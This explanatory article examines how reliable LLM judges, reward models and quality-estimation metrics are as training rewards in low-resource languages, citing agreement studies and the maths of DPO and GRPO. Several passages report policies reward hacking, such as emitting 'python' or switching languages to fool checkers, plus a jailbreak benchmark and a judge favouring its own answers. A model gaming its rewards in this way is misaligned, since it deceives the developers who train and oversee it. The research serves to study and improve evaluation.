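# How reliable are model-generated reward signals in low-resource languages?

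## What is a model-generated reward, and what would make it reliable?

A model-generated reward is a number or preference label that a machine-learning model assigns to a language model's output, and that developers use to train the language model. Developers usually build a chat assistant or translation system by training a model on a large amount of text, then refining it with feedback on its answers. At first, people gave this feedback by reading two answers and marking the better one. Because that work is slow and expensive, other models, or the model being trained, now do much of it.

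In Yoruba, Bhojpuri or Maasai, there is often no ready alternative to model-generated rewards. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) describes high-quality preference data as virtually non-existent in many languages. The shortage of annotators that limits this data also leaves few people to check the labels that models supply instead. To be reliable, a model's scores should agree with native speakers' judgments, stay the same when only the language changes, and still track quality after another model has trained for some time to raise them. These requirements are separate, so an evaluator that ranks Yoruba answers correctly may still score all of them two points below equally good English ones.

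### Four sources of reward

Suppose a Swahili prompt asks a model for a translation: "Tafsiri kwa Kiswahili: Boil the water before you drink it." The model produces two answers. Answer A, "Chemsha maji kabla ya kuyanywa", is correct. Answer B, "Chemsha maji baada ya kuyanywa", is just as fluent, but it replaces *kabla* (before) with *baada* (after), so it says to boil the water after drinking it. The scores in this example are invented.

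An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to assess answers. The developer can supply the prompt, one answer and usually some criteria, and ask for a score, such as 9 out of 10 for answer A and 3 for answer B. Or the developer can supply both answers and ask which is better. This directly produces a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual and low-resource evaluation, found both formats in use.

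A reward model is trained only to score answers. Developers train it on preference pairs to output a single number per answer, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that A beats B at σ(score of A − score of B). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores is meaningful. For example, scores of 2.0 for A and −0.2 for B would give A a 90% chance of beating B.

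Dang and colleagues used one reward model across 23 languages, both to rank answers into preference pairs and to score new answers during training. Its rankings matched those of GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time on average, from 84.4% in Turkish to 91.0% in Portuguese among the languages they list, but this doesn't show whether native speakers would have made the same choices. One answer in each non-English pair was also a machine translation from English. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of cases, so the preference labels largely marked which answer was translated.

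Quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a translation is using only the source sentence and the translation, without a reference translation. A QE metric might give A and B similar scores, such as 0.88 and 0.84, because the sentences are nearly identical. The fourth source is the model itself. Developers can prompt it to grade its own answers, which is the basis of self-rewarding loops, or they can sample many answers and reward the most common one. If the model produced B because it confuses *kabla* with *baada*, its grade may well reflect the same confusion.

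A developer can turn scores from any of these sources into a preference pair by marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The pair omits the size of the gap, so scores of 0.88 and 0.84 produce the same label as scores of 9 and 3.

### From score to training update

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and, for a pair in which A won, minimises

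loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the frozen copy's probability, and β sets the cost of drifting away from the copy. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely. The update is larger the more the model's current ranking contradicts the label. With correct labels this concentrates training on the model's mistakes, but a wrong label gets its greatest weight exactly where the model had the order right.

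Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works on scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, scored them all and compared each with the rest of its group. The comparison is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Four answers with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, under a penalty for straying from a reference model. The group average replaces a second network that older methods had to train to predict the expected reward. The model in training goes by the name of the policy.

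### Which languages count as low-resource?

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, though researchers draw the line in different places. Many start from the six classes in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper measures raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of entries in two dataset catalogues, LDC and ELRA. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of those classified, with almost no data of either kind. Bhojpuri is in class 1, with some text and hardly any labels, and Swahili and Zulu are in class 2. Class 5 has seven languages, including English.

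A language's class depends heavily on which data are counted. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) added datasets from the Hugging Face repository, which changed the class of 87 languages, 84 of them upwards. Welsh rose from 1 to 3 and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4. Class 1 also included both Gorontalo, which has a million native speakers and is not in Google Translate, and Gujarati, which has 56 million speakers and is in Google Translate. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes measuring a language's raw text using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of Wikipedia, though Ranathunga and de Silva counted only 160 languages in Common Crawl, compared with 318 in Wikipedia.

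Cut-offs vary too. The survey of multilingual LLM judges treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, though it notes that the scheme predates large language models. By that rule, 19 of its 33 papers include a low-resource language, but only 13 do if class 3, which contains Indonesian, is excluded. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, stops at class 2 and uses a limit of one million public sentence pairs for languages without a class. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers and found no common definition. Besides data, the papers cited poverty, missing software, a lack of trained linguists and how much say the community has over what gets built. None of the data-based cut-offs counts preference labels separately, although a developer would need them to check a reward.

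### Measures of agreement

Testing an evaluator against human judgments or known answers is called meta-evaluation. Its simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the evaluator picks the same answer as a person, which would be 50% with random guessing.

Raw agreement can flatter an evaluator when one verdict dominates. Suppose a judge and a native speaker each accept 90% of answers. They would agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

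κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would agree 82% of the time by chance, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two raters. If all the raters are language models, a high kappa may just reflect a shared mistake.

For numerical scores, the usual measures of agreement are correlations. Pearson's r measures how closely evaluator and human scores follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so stretching part of the scale doesn't change it. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of items that the evaluator and humans put in the same order, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Adding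 a constant to every score changes none of these measures, so an evaluator that marks every Swahili answer two points too low can still correlate perfectly with Swahili speakers.

The level at which a correlation is computed also matters. A segment-level correlation compares scores for individual sentences or answers. A system-level correlation compares each system's average score over a test set, and averaging over 1,000 sentences shrinks independent random error about 32-fold. A metric can therefore rank translation systems well even if it ranks individual translations badly. DPO and GRPO need accurate rankings of individual answers to the same prompt. Even a segment-level correlation may overstate how well a metric does this, because when different prompts are pooled, telling easy sentences from hard ones also raises the correlation.

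### A simple model of a score

A small equation helps to separate the ways in which a score can be wrong. It is an illustration, and real evaluators need not obey it:

score = a + b × quality + error

Quality is the rating a competent native speaker would assign. The values of a and b depend on the language, and the error is random and averages zero. If b is the same in two languages, the difference in a is the language offset, the amount by which the evaluator scores one language higher or lower at equal quality. A small b means good and bad answers get nearly the same score.

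Now let GRPO sample a group of answers, all in Swahili. Subtracting the group average leaves

score − average score = b × (quality − average quality) + (error − average error)

and a has disappeared. If there were no error, the standard deviation of the scores would be b times that of quality, so dividing by it would remove b as well, provided b is positive. An evaluator that is harsh on Swahili and squeezes its marks into a narrow band would then train a model as well as a perfect one. The offset cancels in DPO too: Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

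Error changes the picture. In a large group the advantage is roughly

advantage = r × (standardised quality) + √(1 − r²) × (standardised error)

where r is the correlation between score and quality within the group. The two squared weights always add up to one, so the advantages have the same overall size however little of them is signal. Suppose that on a 100-point scale, differences in quality move English scores by 10 points and Swahili scores by a tenth of a point, with a random error of one point in both. The Swahili correlation is then about 0.1. Without the division, Swahili advantages would be a tenth the size of English ones. With it, they are equally large, and 99% of the variance in the Swahili ones is noise. An answer one standard deviation better than its group's average gets a positive advantage just 54% of the time. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses such sign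 flips for the inconsistency of LLM judges. With only two answers in a group, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division keeps nothing but the sign of the difference, and a gap of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a gap of fifty.

Experiments in other settings support the concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on reward-model scores with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers judged by GPT-4o, from 48.7% to 52.6%. Dropping it made little difference on mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards, as the equation would predict. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same inflation of tiny gaps in image generation and links it to reward hacking, in which a model raises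 its reward by exploiting the reward's errors instead of improving its output.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits the division with steadier training, which is a reason to keep it, but *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the update grows as the spread of rewards within a prompt shrinks. Both can be true, depending on whether the spread is narrow because the evaluator scores consistently or because it cannot tell the answers apart. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives questions unequal weight, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it. In multilingual training, however, omitting the division means that a language with a small b gets small updates even where the ranking is accurate.

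### Where the language offset does not cancel

The term *a* cancels only if all the answers being compared are in the same language. Suppose an evaluator scores Swahili answers two points lower than English answers of equal quality. A developer who keeps only answers that score at least 7 will discard Swahili answers that would have scored 8 in English. If a preference pair compares an English answer that should score 7 with a Swahili answer that should score 8, the evaluator will give them 7 and 6, and the pair will be labeled with the English answer as the better one.

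A policy that can choose its language creates a subtler problem. Suppose it produces four equally good answers to a Swahili prompt, three in Swahili and one in English, and they score 6, 6, 6 and 8. The English answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each Swahili answer gets −0.58, so training pushes the policy towards English even though the English answer was no better. The result of Rafailov and colleagues no longer applies because the offset now depends on the answer, not just the prompt.

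Policies do find such routes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme test in which a checker rejected every correct arithmetic answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model stayed closer to English and inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that a translation model trained on a Japanese readability score and an accuracy score avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese characters altogether. Wrong-language output is also a risk with QE rewards.

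### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

Published meta-evaluations often give a correlation, whereas training depends on getting pairs in the right order. If score and quality are jointly normal, one converts into the other. Draw two answers at random. The difference in their scores and the difference in their quality are again jointly normal with the same correlation r, and the probability that both differences have the same sign is

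pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation r | Pairwise accuracy | Wrong labels per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 14 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 47 |

An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 ranks one pair of answers in three incorrectly. Its accuracy may be even lower in training, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. For example, suppose an evaluator has r = 0.8 on a varied test set. If quality varies half as much within a prompt as it does across that test set and the error stays the same, r falls to 0.55 and pairwise accuracy falls from 80% to 69%.

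### Random and systematic error

Wrong labels do not all harm training equally. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and adopted a distinction from Egashira and colleagues. An error is random if, among answers of the same true correctness, it does not depend on the prompt or the answer. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. For a checker that gives only 0 or 1, random error has the same form as the score model above:

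average reward = p + (1 − p − n) × correctness

where p is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and n the rate at which it rejects right ones. The group average removes p, which plays the part of a. The bracket plays the part of b. While it is positive, learning goes in the right direction at a reduced speed; at zero nothing useful happens, and below zero the model gets worse.

Some models can learn well even when many of their rewards are wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped. Wrong rewards can also slow learning, which can mean a worse final model if the training budget is fixed.

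Systematic error can do far more damage, because a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers it. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked perfectly, and added one fault at a time to the checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the clean checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, since a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers within a band around the true value caused a plateau, and removing half of the band made the results worse, even though it lowered the initial error rate.

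The same test applies to the biases of LLM judges that Zheng and colleagues identified in 2023. A policy can exploit a preference for longer answers by writing more, but a preference for whichever answer comes first only adds noise if the developer shuffles the order. In a low-resource language, the likely triggers are harder to list in advance. They might include English loanwords or the stiff phrasing of translated text, but that is conjecture, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review also gives a reason to distrust accuracy figures from before training, since one checker without access to reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

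## Do LLM judges agree with native speakers?

LLM judges and native speakers mostly agree about which models are better overall. They agree much less about individual answers, and training uses labels on individual answers. Agreement is usually even lower in the low-resource languages that researchers have tested, though recent judges have narrowed the gap. Most low-resource languages have no such test.

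### GPT-4 and its generous marks

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed to be the first comparison of an LLM judge with human raters in languages other than English, reported in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rated about 7,300 texts that a GPT-4-based writing tool had produced in nine languages. Three people also rated each text. They gave it 0, 1 or 2 for how natural it sounded, how good its content was and how well it followed the instructions, and marked yes or no for invented claims and for offensive content.

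On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the human majority was 0.97 in English, 0.82 in Czech and 0.78 in Japanese. Agreement among the human raters was 0.98, 0.89 and 0.91. GPT-4 tended to score too generously, giving most texts a 2, including texts that people disagreed about or marked lower. In Portuguese and Chinese, the raters disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or 1 there. Japanese and Czech showed a similar pattern. More detailed instructions seemed to make GPT-4 slightly less generous, but they also slightly lowered agreement. Adding examples of human ratings to the prompt made no clear difference.

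If the generosity raised every score by the same amount, it would cancel out when training compares answers in one language, but a judge that gives 2 to both good and mediocre answers does not distinguish between them. Hada and colleagues could not tell how often this happened because most of the texts were good, so even a judge that always answered 2 would have agreed with people most of the time. They also did not test a low-resource language in the sense used here, since Czech is in class 4 of the six-class scale, one below English.

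The same group's next dataset, METAL, did include Swahili and Bengali. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as 1,000 summaries that GPT-4 wrote in ten languages and native speakers rated. Of the three judges tested, GPT-4 with detailed instructions came closest to the human ratings, but it did worse in lower-resource languages such as Bengali, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the survey of 33 papers.

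*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma et al., 2024) collected far more human judgments, about 90,000, in ten Indian languages. For each language, native speakers wrote five questions about health, five about finance and ten about local culture, such as why film actors rarely rise in politics in Karnataka but do in neighbouring states. Between 12 and 20 models answered in each language. GPT-4 and three native speakers then chose the better answer in 21,690 pairs, and separately scored 2,880 single answers for language, task quality and hallucination (invented claims). The table gives Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the languages.

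| Questions | Pairs: among speakers | Pairs: speakers and GPT-4 | Single answers: among speakers | Single answers: speakers and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 agreed with native speakers almost as well as they agreed with each other when it compared pairs of answers. It fell well short of that level when it judged single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. It did worst on cultural questions. Speakers agreed with each other almost as well on these as on the other questions, so they were not much harder to judge for someone who knew the culture.

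### Why choosing and scoring give different results

Part of the difference comes from how agreement is measured. On single answers, kappa treats two raters as agreeing only if they give the same mark. A judge that always marked one step too high would get a low kappa even if it ranked every answer correctly. When the judge chooses between two answers, its generosity applies to both and doesn't affect the choice. GPT-4 was generous in this study, giving higher marks than speakers for language and task quality and missing hallucinations and grammatical mistakes.

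Generous scoring can't explain all of it, though. A constant offset doesn't change how models rank by average score, yet GPT-4's ranking still matched the speakers' ranking less well when it came from single scores (a Kendall's τ of 0.65) than from pairs (0.76). In Bengali the figures were 0.43 and 0.66. Some of that gap may be sampling noise, because in a language with 14 models, each model's average score is based on 20 answers, while its place in the pairwise ranking is based on about 260 comparisons. In Telugu, agreement was higher with single scores (0.91) than with pairs (0.70).

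Scoring a single answer is also harder than choosing between two. The speakers told Watts and colleagues that pairs were easier because they did not have to assess every aspect of an answer. They also said that checking a single answer for hallucinations meant searching the web. One clear difference is enough to decide a pair, and many pairs in this study probably had one, because they matched strong models with weak ones that had seen little Indian-language text. Preference pairs for training usually contain two similar answers from one model, so a kappa of 0.49 probably overstates agreement on them.

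A judge asked to choose between two answers may pick a winner where there isn't one. When speakers found hallucinations in both answers, GPT-4 still chose one in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for the speakers. DPO would treat each of those choices as a normal preference pair and make one of the two hallucinated answers more likely. GPT-4 also favoured its own answers, a bias that a self-rewarding loop has no other judge to balance. On average, it ranked itself 1.4 places higher than speakers did, the largest such gain among the 11 models compared.

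### Rankings of systems and rankings of answers

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, compared many LLM judges on the same material. They gave the judges the same instructions as human raters and asked for marks from 1 to 7. In the open-ended writing task, the judges marked answers from 16 systems to 46 questions in each of ten languages. The questions set real-life writing tasks, such as a news article about a new shopping complex, and the raters marked naturalness, coherence and instruction following.

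The organisers measured agreement at two levels. At the system level, they checked whether the judge and the human raters scored the same system in each pair higher on average. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 agreed with the raters on 95% of pairs, and Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, on 55%. At the level of individual answers, they compared different systems' answers to the same question and counted a tie as a third possible outcome. GPT-4.1 matched the human raters 57% of the time, Claude 4 56% and Mistral 7B 45%.

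The 57% score is above the 33% expected from random guessing among three outcomes, but still far below 95%. Switching from the weakest judge to the strongest raised system-level accuracy by 40 points but answer-level accuracy by only about 12. A developer who picks a judge for its system-level accuracy could therefore get much less improvement in the training labels than in system-level accuracy. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) also found that larger judges correlate better with people in almost every language and model family, but remain limited in low-resource languages.

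All 13 judges were least accurate on naturalness, the criterion on which human raters saw the widest gaps between systems. That matters for languages in which models produce understandable but stiff text, because training on a reward that can't detect stiffness won't teach a model to write more naturally.

Summaries were harder to judge than open-ended answers. The best judges put 91% of system pairs in the right order but reached only about 50% on individual summaries. GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks to nearly every output of several systems, and GPT-4 had been similarly lenient two years earlier. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that some of the system-level agreement comes from incidental features of the text rather than the qualities being judged. If so, a model trained on those marks could learn the incidental features.

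Most of these figures are averages over languages, and high-resource languages such as German, Japanese and Chinese make up a large part of the task. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least data in the translation test, the organisers left LLM judges and QE metrics out of their automatic ranking because nobody had shown that these methods work for either language. The organisers used chrF++ instead, which counts the character sequences and words that a translation shares with a human reference.

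### Newer judges in African languages and Bashkir

The most recent judges are those in *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether harmful requests in African languages get past a model's safety training. For each of six languages, three native speakers labelled five models' answers to 50 prompts, 1,500 answers in all. They marked an answer "jailbroken" if it gave the harmful help, "refused" if it declined, and "deflected" if it did neither, usually because the model seemed not to have understood. The table shows how often each judge chose the same label as the majority of speakers.

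| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| Average | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% |

The newer judges did better in every language except Swahili, where they did worse. The gap between a judge's best and worst language shrank from 23 points for GPT-4.1 to about 13 for the two newer judges, partly because of their lower Swahili results. Differences of three or four points may be due to chance, since each language has at most 250 answers, all to the same 50 prompts. Neither newer judge reached 70% agreement on average, and a judge that picks a different label from native speakers in almost a third of cases is a poor substitute for them. The direct evidence doesn't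 cover the models Google and Anthropic have released since, which may do better.

Agreement also depended on which model's answers the judges labelled. All three judges agreed with speakers most often on answers from GPT-5.2 and Grok-4, the two models that refused most. By GPT-4.1's own labels, these two refused about 80% of harmful requests in African languages across the whole benchmark. Agreement was lowest on Grok-3, which refused 46%. Refusals are easy to recognise, and the study reports raw agreement, which, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for one label being much more common than the others. GPT-4.1 agreed with speakers on 72% of GPT-5.2's answers. If the speakers labelled answers as refusals as often as GPT-4.1 did, a judge that called every answer a refusal would have agreed with them more often.

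Akinode and colleagues attribute the poor results in Amharic to its script, Ge'ez, which language models split into many more pieces than Latin letters. They place Amharic at a similar resource level to Hausa, so a lack of data alone does not explain the gap. But Amharic is the only one of the six languages not written in Latin script, so the study cannot separate the effect of the script from other differences between the languages.

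Outside Africa, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, compared LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The Spearman correlation between the judges' scores and the speakers' ratings was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for what the researchers call language correctness. Under the normal model from the previous section, judges with these correlations would order about 66%, 61% and 55% of pairs correctly. The 0.16 correlation was not statistically significant, and its p-value of 0.11 implies a sample of about 100 ratings. With a sample that small, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.35, so the study doesn't firmly show that the judges were worse at language correctness than at coherence. Even the grammar scores, which matched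 the speakers' ratings best, would give the wrong preference label for about a third of pairs.

Some researchers use LLM judges to check human work in these languages. *Trust but check* (Belay and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM-assisted review of human translations into African languages. The survey of 33 papers criticises the practice, citing evidence that LLM judges are unreliable for this task unless the prompt contains worked examples. A judge's errors could be unusually harmful here, because the human translations may later serve as the references used to detect such errors.

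### How often researchers check their judges

The survey searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as of November 2025. It found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges. Only 49 of these also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource". Reading those 49 narrowed the set to the 33 in which an LLM evaluated outputs. The search will have missed papers that name a language, such as Yoruba, without using one of those general terms.

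Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language. Eight made no such comparison, and two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself. But the 23 papers did not always check the language that needed checking. One built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used judges in 37 languages but compared GPT-4o with people in only some of them. In those languages, agreement was moderate on whether a text assumed someone's gender (kappa 0.42) and almost nil on overall quality (0.03).

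Three of the eight papers without a check judged outputs in low-resource languages. One used only GPT-4o for Nepali and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual ability. Another used three commercial models to score answers in Yoruba. The third covered 18 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba, and treated GPT-4o's preferences as the correct answers. It then trained a cheaper judge to imitate those preferences and reported a correlation of 0.91 between the two judges' rankings. That correlation measures how closely the cheaper judge reproduces GPT-4o's judgments, including its mistakes.

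The choice of judges was narrow too. Of the 33 papers, 26 used GPT models as judges and ten of those used no others, so an error common to GPT models could go unnoticed in much of this literature. Only three papers used open models exclusively. Language coverage was also uneven. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight papers, six of which focused on South Asia. The only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and no paper covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or a language of the Pacific Islands.

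The survey makes four recommendations:

- **Check the judge in every language where it will be used.** A result from English does not carry over, and the risk grows if the judge and the model it evaluates are the same, as is likely when few models support a language.
- **Keep people involved.** Native speakers should rate at least a small subset of the outputs, and researchers should report statistical confidence along with the agreement.
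- **Compare the judge with older metrics.** Where human references exist, a simple measure such as chrF can catch text in the wrong language variety that a judge might accept.
- **Test more than general language ability.** A judge may know a language but not its culture, or may fail on medical or legal text.

All four concern judges that evaluate finished systems. The survey left out papers in which LLMs label data for training, so it does not show how often developers check a judge before using it as a reward. Developers have more reason to check a judge used for training, because a wrong label changes the model itself.

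### The limits of human labels

Native speakers also make rating errors, which limits how much agreement a study can show. Suppose three speakers each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 68% of pairs, and their majority vote will be right on about 90%, so even a perfect judge would match the majority on only about 90%. A judge that matched the majority on 68% of pairs would seem as good as a human rater, but it would be right on only about 73%, compared with 80% for each speaker. Its 68% isn't comparable to the speakers' 68% because it is measured against the majority vote, which is more accurate than a single speaker. The same caution applies to *PARIKSHA*, where GPT-4's kappa of 0.49 on pairs looks close to the speakers' 0.54.

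Native speakers and LLM judges can also share a bias, which raises agreement without making either more accurate. In *PARIKSHA*, both GPT-4 and the speakers tended to prefer the longer answer, and the speakers' preference was slightly stronger. A model trained on either set of labels could learn to write longer answers that are no better.

Answers on which speakers disagree are also hard to use when testing a judge. *TukaBench* left out answers to which three speakers gave three different labels, on the grounds that they probably have no single right label. This is reasonable, but it can make a judge look better than it would be in use, because a judge in a training loop has to label those answers too. In the study by Hada and colleagues, GPT-4's tendency to give overly high scores was most visible on text that speakers disagreed about.

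Studies often have too few annotators to settle such questions. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a collection of translated documents, recruited three native speakers for each African language, mainly translators who had helped to create the dataset. Its budget limited human ratings to five languages. Each speaker rated 80 documents, but agreement among the three can be measured only on the 30 per language that they all rated. People who wrote the reference translations may also favour wording like their own. In *PARIKSHA*, most of the annotators had never worked with answers from a language model before, and some found hallucination a difficult idea to apply. Low agreement on that criterion may therefore be due as much to the raters' training as to the judge.

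The raters' variety of the language also matters. In the WMT25 translation task, models asked for Egyptian Arabic mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Human raters marked this down sharply, but the automatic ranking, which combined two LLM judges with three other metrics, did not show the problem. Human raters can make the opposite mistake, marking a correct sentence as wrong because they don't know its dialect. If three annotators share a dialect, they may all reject a correct sentence from another one. Their agreement would then be high, and an LLM judge that accepted the sentence would appear wrong. The survey therefore recommends that researchers report who their annotators were, how well they knew the language and the subject, and which speakers they represent.

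## Does the verdict stay the same when only the language changes?

The verdict often changes with the language. Judges from 2024 and 2025 regularly accepted an answer in one language and rejected the same answer in another, especially when one of the languages was low-resource. By November 2026, a leading model gave almost identical right-or-wrong verdicts in 23 languages, though cheaper judges still did not. It is less clear whether the newest judges are as consistent on open-ended answers.

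### The parallel-data test

A researcher can test this directly using questions and answers that have the same meaning in several languages. A judge assesses each version separately, and the researcher counts how often its verdicts differ. People don't have to rate the answers, so the test can be used in languages without human ratings.

Suppose a judge accepts the English advice to boil water before drinking it and rejects the same advice in Swahili. At least one of those verdicts is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which. A judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both languages, and one that accepted everything would always be consistent, so consistency doesn't prove that a judge is reliable.

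Translation errors can look like judge errors. If the translator wrote *baada* (after) instead of *kabla* (before), the Swahili advice is wrong and the judge is right to reject it, but the test still counts a changed verdict. A stiff translation also deserves a lower mark for naturalness. These faults are probably most common in the languages that translation systems handle worst, and judges are probably weakest in those languages too.

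Translation can also raise scores. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired human-written texts with versions machine-translated into another language and back. They gave GPT-4o 200 pairs in each of 30 languages, showing each pair in both orders. It rarely preferred the machine-translated version in high-resource languages but did so much more often in low-resource ones. A judge with this preference could do well on a translated test set but mark down text by native writers.

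### Five judges in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the parallel-data test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. The five tasks were reading questions, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. The judges saw only the datasets' reference answers, so an ideal judge would have accepted all of them. They treated a judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater and reported an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. The individual results they list average less, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for marks from 1 to 5.

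These kappas make the judges look more erratic than they were, because nearly all the verdicts should have been "yes". Aya, for example, accepted 96.86% of the answers to the reading questions and had a kappa of 0.30. The chance that two unrelated verdicts agree at that acceptance rate is

0.9686² + 0.0314² = 0.939

and a kappa of 0.30 puts the actual agreement 30% of the way from there to 1:

0.939 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.939) = 0.957

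On the reading questions, then, Aya gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted only 66% of them. By the same calculation, its verdicts in any two languages agreed 79% of the time. So despite its higher kappa, GPT-4o changed its verdict on summaries five times as often as Aya did on the reading questions.

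The low kappa indicates that most of Aya's mistakes came from the language or the translation, not from questions that were hard in every language. Every rejection in this test was a mistake, and when Aya rejected an answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another only about 32% of the time.

Judges' verdicts generally matched their own English verdicts more closely in European languages. On the reading questions, Cohen's kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 across three judges. On mathematics, Llama's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002, which is chance level. Part of this difference is due to the task, since kappas were mostly around 0.2 on mathematics, while some reached 0.8 on summaries.

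Among Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, consistency did not rise steadily with size, and the 14-billion model was more consistent than the largest one on translation. Fu and Liu also saw no clear benefit from Aya's multilingual training, but that conclusion depends on using kappa. When their results are converted to raw agreement, Aya changes its verdict between two languages less often than GPT-4o on reading questions (4% against 9%) and more often on mathematics (40% against 20%). Fu and Liu suspect that Aya had little training in mathematics, which would mean that a judge needs to be good at the task as well as the language.

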